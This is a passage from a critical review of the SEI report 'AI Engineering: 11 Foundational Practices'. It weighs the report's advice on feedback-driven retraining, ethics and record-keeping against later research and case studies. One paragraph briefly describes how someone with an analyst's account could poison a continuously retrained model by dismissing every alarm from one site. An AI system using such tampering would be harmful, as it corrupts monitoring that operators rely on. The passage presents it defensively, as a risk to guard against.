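Horneman and colleagues also want teams to automate the capture of human feedback as far as possible and use it to retrain models. In the same paragraph, they tell teams to watch for tampering and account for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They don't say how to reconcile these warnings with the advice to retrain on human feedback, though both warnings give good reasons to distrust that feedback.

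If tired analysts wrongly accept one in ten false alarms at launch, they will record about 50 false alarms a day as relevant, alongside the 95 real finds. The recorded share of correct alarms then rises from 16% to 25%, making the system look better than it is. If the model retrains on these records, about a third of its new "relevant" examples will be wrong, and it may learn to raise more false alarms of the same kind.

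Somebody with access to an analyst's account could tamper with the model by the same route, dismissing every alarm from one site until the model learned to ignore that site. Pons and Ozkaya consider continuously learning models "very fragile to adversarial attack" for this sort of reason.

The safest way to follow practice 7 is probably to automate the collection of feedback but let a person decide what the model learns from it. A second analyst could spend about an hour a day rechecking 30 alarms without seeing the score or the first analyst's decision. The team would test each retrained model on trusted images before someone approved its release. This slows the response to drift, so the agency might put up with extra false alarms for a few weeks each winter. It also adds work for people. Pons and Ozkaya note that in some fields users cannot supply the data needed to validate a model.

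Horneman and colleagues point out that managers are also prone to automation bias. A manager who hears that the model finds 95% of relevant images may cut the number of analysts, even though those analysts are the main way to discover that the figure has changed. A manager should worry if analysts reject fewer alarms as their workload grows, or if they approve known false alarms that the team has planted.

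### Ethics as design and policy

In practice 11, Horneman and colleagues ask teams to evaluate every aspect of a system for ethical problems. Each of their brief examples shows why neither developers nor policymakers can handle these problems alone.

Whether an autonomous military drone may attack without a person's approval is a policy decision, and programmers shouldn't settle it by default. But even if the policy requires approval, the system's designers determine whether the operator has a real chance to refuse. The requirement achieves little if the operator has only four seconds to decide and the screen doesn't show the target clearly.

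For facial recognition, the concern is whether the data represents people of different ethnicities, genders and disabilities. Developers can measure errors for each group and collect more examples from groups for which the system performs poorly. Improving accuracy doesn't determine whether the organisation should be identifying people at all, and it could make unwanted surveillance more effective. Collecting more faces also raises privacy questions.

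The law often forbids discrimination in credit and employment decisions based on protected characteristics, such as race or sex. Horneman and colleagues classify the use of these characteristics as an issue of model structure. Leaving them out of the model may not prevent discrimination, because other data, such as an address or a career break, can partly reveal them. Developers may also need the characteristics to check whether the model treats groups differently, and somebody has to decide whether the organisation may collect them for that purpose.

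Sometimes the values conflict. Suppose a lender applies the same cut-off to everyone and approves 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another. Equalising the rates would require different cut-offs, so two people with the same score could get different answers. Either policy could be considered fair. Horneman and colleagues tell teams to account for organisational and societal values but give no rule for settling such conflicts.

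There may be no rule that works for drones, faces and loans alike, but "AI Engineering: 11 Foundational Practices" could still have specified who should decide, which a manager can arrange. Someone with authority outside the development team should make the choice and record the reasons, and the developers should turn it into a test the system must pass. The image agency, for example, might limit how far false alarms per household can differ between districts, since false alarms subject residents to needless inspections. An organisation that has an ethics policy but no such tests, or whose developers chose the cut-off without asking anyone, has followed only half of practice 11.

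## Who has used the report and what evidence supports it

### Citations and actual use

Few publications refer to the eleven practices. A search by title and by the three authors' names turns up a set of slides, a reading list and a blog post. None describes a team that applied the practices to a real system.

In slides presented in 2021, Ozkaya cited the report for its premise that AI systems are software systems. On a later slide, Ozkaya repeated the headings of practices 3, 7 and 11 almost word for word to argue that good software architecture makes it easier to predict how data and other components will interact. Ozkaya co-wrote the report, so these citations are not evidence that anyone else found it useful.

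The reading list, which has 84 resources on software engineering for machine learning, is more independent. An index page for it, Context Awesome's *awesome-seml*, files the report under "Broad Overviews", and a copy of the list, *awesome seml*, marks the report as a must-read. *AI Engineering Foundational Practices*, a blog post by gurpreet-ai, recommends the practices to organisations starting to build or buy AI, but otherwise only restates them.

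The reading list accompanies a survey by Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, reported in *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020). They collected 29 practices from academic papers, company white papers and blogs, and did not cite the SEI report. They may have missed it, since its title uses "AI Engineering" and none of the search phrases they list as successful mentions AI.

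A short list of citations is weak evidence about how many people follow the advice. The licence lets organisations adapt the text for internal use, and those that did so would have little reason to announce it. But without such announcements, nobody can identify a project that went better because of the report.

The practices had not become a government-wide standard by April 2021. Drawing on the work of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US president and Congress, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found no broadly directed standards for building AI systems in line with official principles. The SEI report is voluntary, so it wouldn't count as such a standard even if it were widely read.

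### What the SEI did next

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's sponsorship of an SEI initiative on AI engineering was announced in October 2020. The announcement does not mention the 2019 report, so it is not evidence that the report led to the initiative. By April 2021 the SEI was describing the initiative's aims in terms of human-centred, robust and secure, and scalable AI. It also released white papers on these three "pillars", according to ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon’s SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*.

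Gaston (2021), in *The Beginnings of AI Engineering*, traces the pillars to a 2019 workshop on AI engineering for defence and national security. The workshop and the report date from the same year, and the same discussions may have fed both, but Gaston, who directed the SEI's AI division, does not mention the eleven practices. The slides define the pillars as follows:

- Human-centred AI works with and for people. This pillar includes understanding the context of use and giving people ways to oversee the system.
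- Robust and secure AI operates reliably when it meets uncertainty or threats. This includes testing as well as security.
- Scalable AI copes with the size, speed and complexity of the mission. This includes managing data and models across an organisation.

Most of the eleven practices fit under one of the pillars. Practice 1 fits least well, because the pillars describe qualities that an AI system should have, and practice 1 is about whether to build one at all. A manager who learned only the pillars could miss that question, which matters because practitioners often blame failures on a poorly understood problem.

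Later researchers seem to know the SEI's work mainly through these newer publications, though only two papers support this. *A Case Study on AI Engineering Practices* (Grote and Bogner, 2023) introduces the field with the 2020 initiative and the SEI's 2021 definition of AI engineering. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on engineers who supervise AI agents, describes the field in terms of the three pillars.

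Horneman and colleagues left acquisition and operations to future reports, and Novak's 2021 paper covers much of acquisition. It pairs each problem with possible remedies. For example, officials who write requirements for defence systems often lack the vocabulary to specify AI, so Novak recommends training them in AI acquisition. Models that score equally well in testing can behave differently in use, so a team can build many and keep the one that does best on stress tests, though this is expensive. A purchasing office could do more with these remedies than with the eleven practices. However, the paper is a high-level survey of acquisition and policy, and it isn't written mainly for officers who run AI systems in the field.

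Some of the SEI's later work in effect corrects practice 7's advice on retraining. Ozkaya's 2021 slides presented work by SEI colleagues on problems with automated retraining. A typical automated pipeline refits the old model to new data without information about why the model performed as it did or an informed way to combine the new data with the old.

The SEI team's solution adds three steps before retraining: comparing the new data statistically with the old, auditing what the model missed and the consequences of those misses, and selecting and weighting the data for the next version. The agency with the aerial images might find the long winter shadows in the first step, before the model learned from them. Anyone who follows practice 7 today should probably include these steps.

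### How far research supports the practices

Research from outside the SEI provides stronger evidence for the problems that Horneman and colleagues describe than for their remedies. Amershi and colleagues studied teams at Microsoft, described a nine-stage machine learning workflow, and identified three ways the work differs from other software development. Finding, managing and versioning data is harder, which fits practices 3 and 6. Teams need a wider range of skills, which fits practice 2. Models can affect one another during training even if developers meant to keep them separate, which fits practice 9.

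This is useful confirmation from a large company, but it doesn't show that integrated teams or loose coupling solve the problems. The agreement is also less independent than it looks, because a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues had already described the entanglement of components, and both groups may have had it in mind.

Grote and Bogner tried ten practices on a working system, a program that predicts which shares will rise and buys them automatically. One developer did most of the work on it over three months. The researchers chose the practices from 62 in two earlier publications, one of them the survey by Serban and colleagues. They applied each practice where they expected it to help, and wrote 28 field notes with ratings from very ineffective (−−) to very effective (++). Six of the ten resemble practices in the SEI report, although the matching below is approximate and was not done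 by Grote and Bogner.

| Practice in the trading study | Rating | Closest SEI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Work with experts from several fields | ++ | 2, integrated teams |
| Automate checks on data quality | + | 3, data management |
| Sort the model's errors by type and cost | + | 8, uncertain output |
| Keep measuring model quality and drift | + | 7, monitoring and feedback |
| Log predictions with model version and input | 0 | 6, records and versions |
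| Express the training objective as a simple metric | − | 1, a well-defined problem |

The other four, which include reviewing training code and tuning models automatically, all received a +. They concern programming details that Horneman and colleagues leave out.

The top-rated practice took less than three hours of outside experts' time. The developers had assumed that about 90% of the system's purchases needed to make money, until a stockbroker told them that even the best traders manage only 55–60%. One of their models was right 83% of the time and would still have lost money, which happens when the average loss is more than about five times the average gain. They then aimed for at least 60% and worked on making the losses smaller and the gains larger. This is the clearest evidence for practice 2 in any of these studies. It also supports practice 1, since the developers had been pursuing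 the wrong target.

The automated data checks found that 17 of 716 shares had gaps of up to 28 days in their price records. Nobody would have found most of the data problems by hand among more than 9,000 files.

Two other episodes fit the SEI's advice. The first matches practice 4 almost exactly. Many papers recommended support vector machines, an established type of algorithm, for predicting share prices, but these performed poorly on the developers' data. A simple method that compares each new case with the most similar past ones gave the best results. In the second episode, the developers built the overall system before the model, and then had to rework the system whenever they found a better way to predict. Grote and Bogner thought afterwards that they should probably have used more custom interfaces to isolate such changes, as practice 9 would suggest.

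Logging scored 0 because the logs seldom helped the developers improve the model. But Practice 6 is meant to help a team explain or undo a decision months later, and the developers didn't run the system long enough to need that. The minus for the simple metric is more of a problem for the SEI's advice. The researchers could not find a goal that was both measurable and easy to understand, and had to simulate the whole system to estimate its profit. Practice 1 is to start with a well-defined problem, but some teams may only be able to define it after a few failed models.

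All the ratings are the researchers' opinions of their own work, and they had no system built without the practices to compare it with. The ten practices also don't cover defence against attackers (practice 5) or ethics (practice 11).

The survey by Serban and colleagues is broader and shallower. They asked 313 practitioners how far their teams had adopted the 29 practices and what effects they saw. Logging predictions with the model version and input data contributed strongly to traceability, yet it ranked only 19th in adoption. These results support the record-keeping in practice 6 and suggest that a manager shouldn't assume a team already does it.

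The survey's statistical models predicted the reported effects very well from the adopted practices. However, each respondent reported both, which weakens this evidence because someone who is proud of a team may rate its methods and its results highly. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived effects and had not established that these match actual ones.

The adoption figures are probably more reliable, and they help explain why Horneman and colleagues began by reminding readers that AI systems are software. Automated regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken existing features, ranked 27th of the 29 practices by adoption. Versioning of data and models ranked third, and enforcing fairness and privacy, the nearest match to practice 11, ranked 21st. Government organisations, which are close to the SEI's intended readers, adopted fewer practices than technology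 companies.

SE-ML, the project behind the survey, later reviewed 108 articles published from 2022 to 2025. The largest group dealt with responsible machine learning, including fairness, transparency and governance, so a manager who wants to put practice 11 into effect can now choose from several catalogues of methods. Data engineering (practice 3) and the collection of users' feedback (practice 7) received much less attention, and the reviewers say the most effective ways of collecting feedback remain unclear. They describe their choice of neglected topics as subjective, but if they are right, an organisation will have to work out much of the detail of these two practices for itself.

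### The missing data and thresholds

The main objection to "AI Engineering: 11 Foundational Practices" is that readers cannot verify its advice or tell whether a team has followed it. Horneman and colleagues provide no data or measurable thresholds, and they give no source for their one statistic, "nine out of ten". Practice 10 calls for "sufficient time and expertise", which two teams could both claim to have provided even if one had ten times the other's budget. Serban and colleagues similarly describe the practices in the Microsoft study as broad and often not actionable.

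Horneman and colleagues wrote the report early in the development of AI engineering and did not present the 11 practices as a finished standard. They call the practices "a foundation" and say they will define "better codified" engineering and data management practices, and tools, as they build and use AI systems.

The lack of thresholds also seems less serious than it first appears. Alenezi points out that a success rate of 94% may be fine in one setting and unusable in another. The trading system is an even better example, because a universal rule of 90% precision would have pushed its developers further in the wrong direction. The report could have included a paragraph on how to set a threshold, such as by weighing the harm from a miss against the harm from a false alarm.

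The lack of data is harder to excuse. The report draws on its authors' work in three fields, and even a few anonymous cases would have helped readers judge which practices matter most. Managers need that evidence even if the list is only a foundation, because they still have to decide which practices to fund first.

The SEI has kept part of its promise. Ozkaya, Grace Lewis and Stephany Bellomo interviewed practitioners about failures caused by data scientists, software engineers and operations staff making different assumptions about the same system. They sorted the information that people had failed to share into seven categories and 34 attributes, and checked the result with a survey. They then used these findings and the literature to produce seven machine-readable forms covering, for example, the training data, the trained model and the environment where the system will run. It is much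 easier for a manager to see whether a team has filled in a form than to judge whether its experts are "highly integrated".

SE-ML's *Engineering best practices for Machine Learning* goes further than the SEI report, listing more than 40 practices, nearly all with a difficulty rating. It splits what the SEI covers in practice 6 into separate tasks, and rates versioning as basic, logging predictions as medium and providing audit trails as advanced. A team with little experience could use the ratings to decide where to start.

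The guide by Crichton and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is the most useful of these for assigning work. It places each step in a stage of AI adoption, from planning to operation and improvement. It also names the teams most likely to carry out the step, lists references that explain how, and links the step to the recommendation behind it. A manager at the image agency learns from the SEI report that records should let the team trace an output, but then has to decide who will keep them and from when. The Georgetown guide is designed to help with both decisions.

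The Georgetown guide draws on academic papers as well as industry reports and other informal literature. Serban and colleagues used similar material and warned that it lacks strong empirical evidence for its claims. Readers can trace a step in the guide to its source, which they can't do with the SEI report, but that source may be only another expert's opinion.
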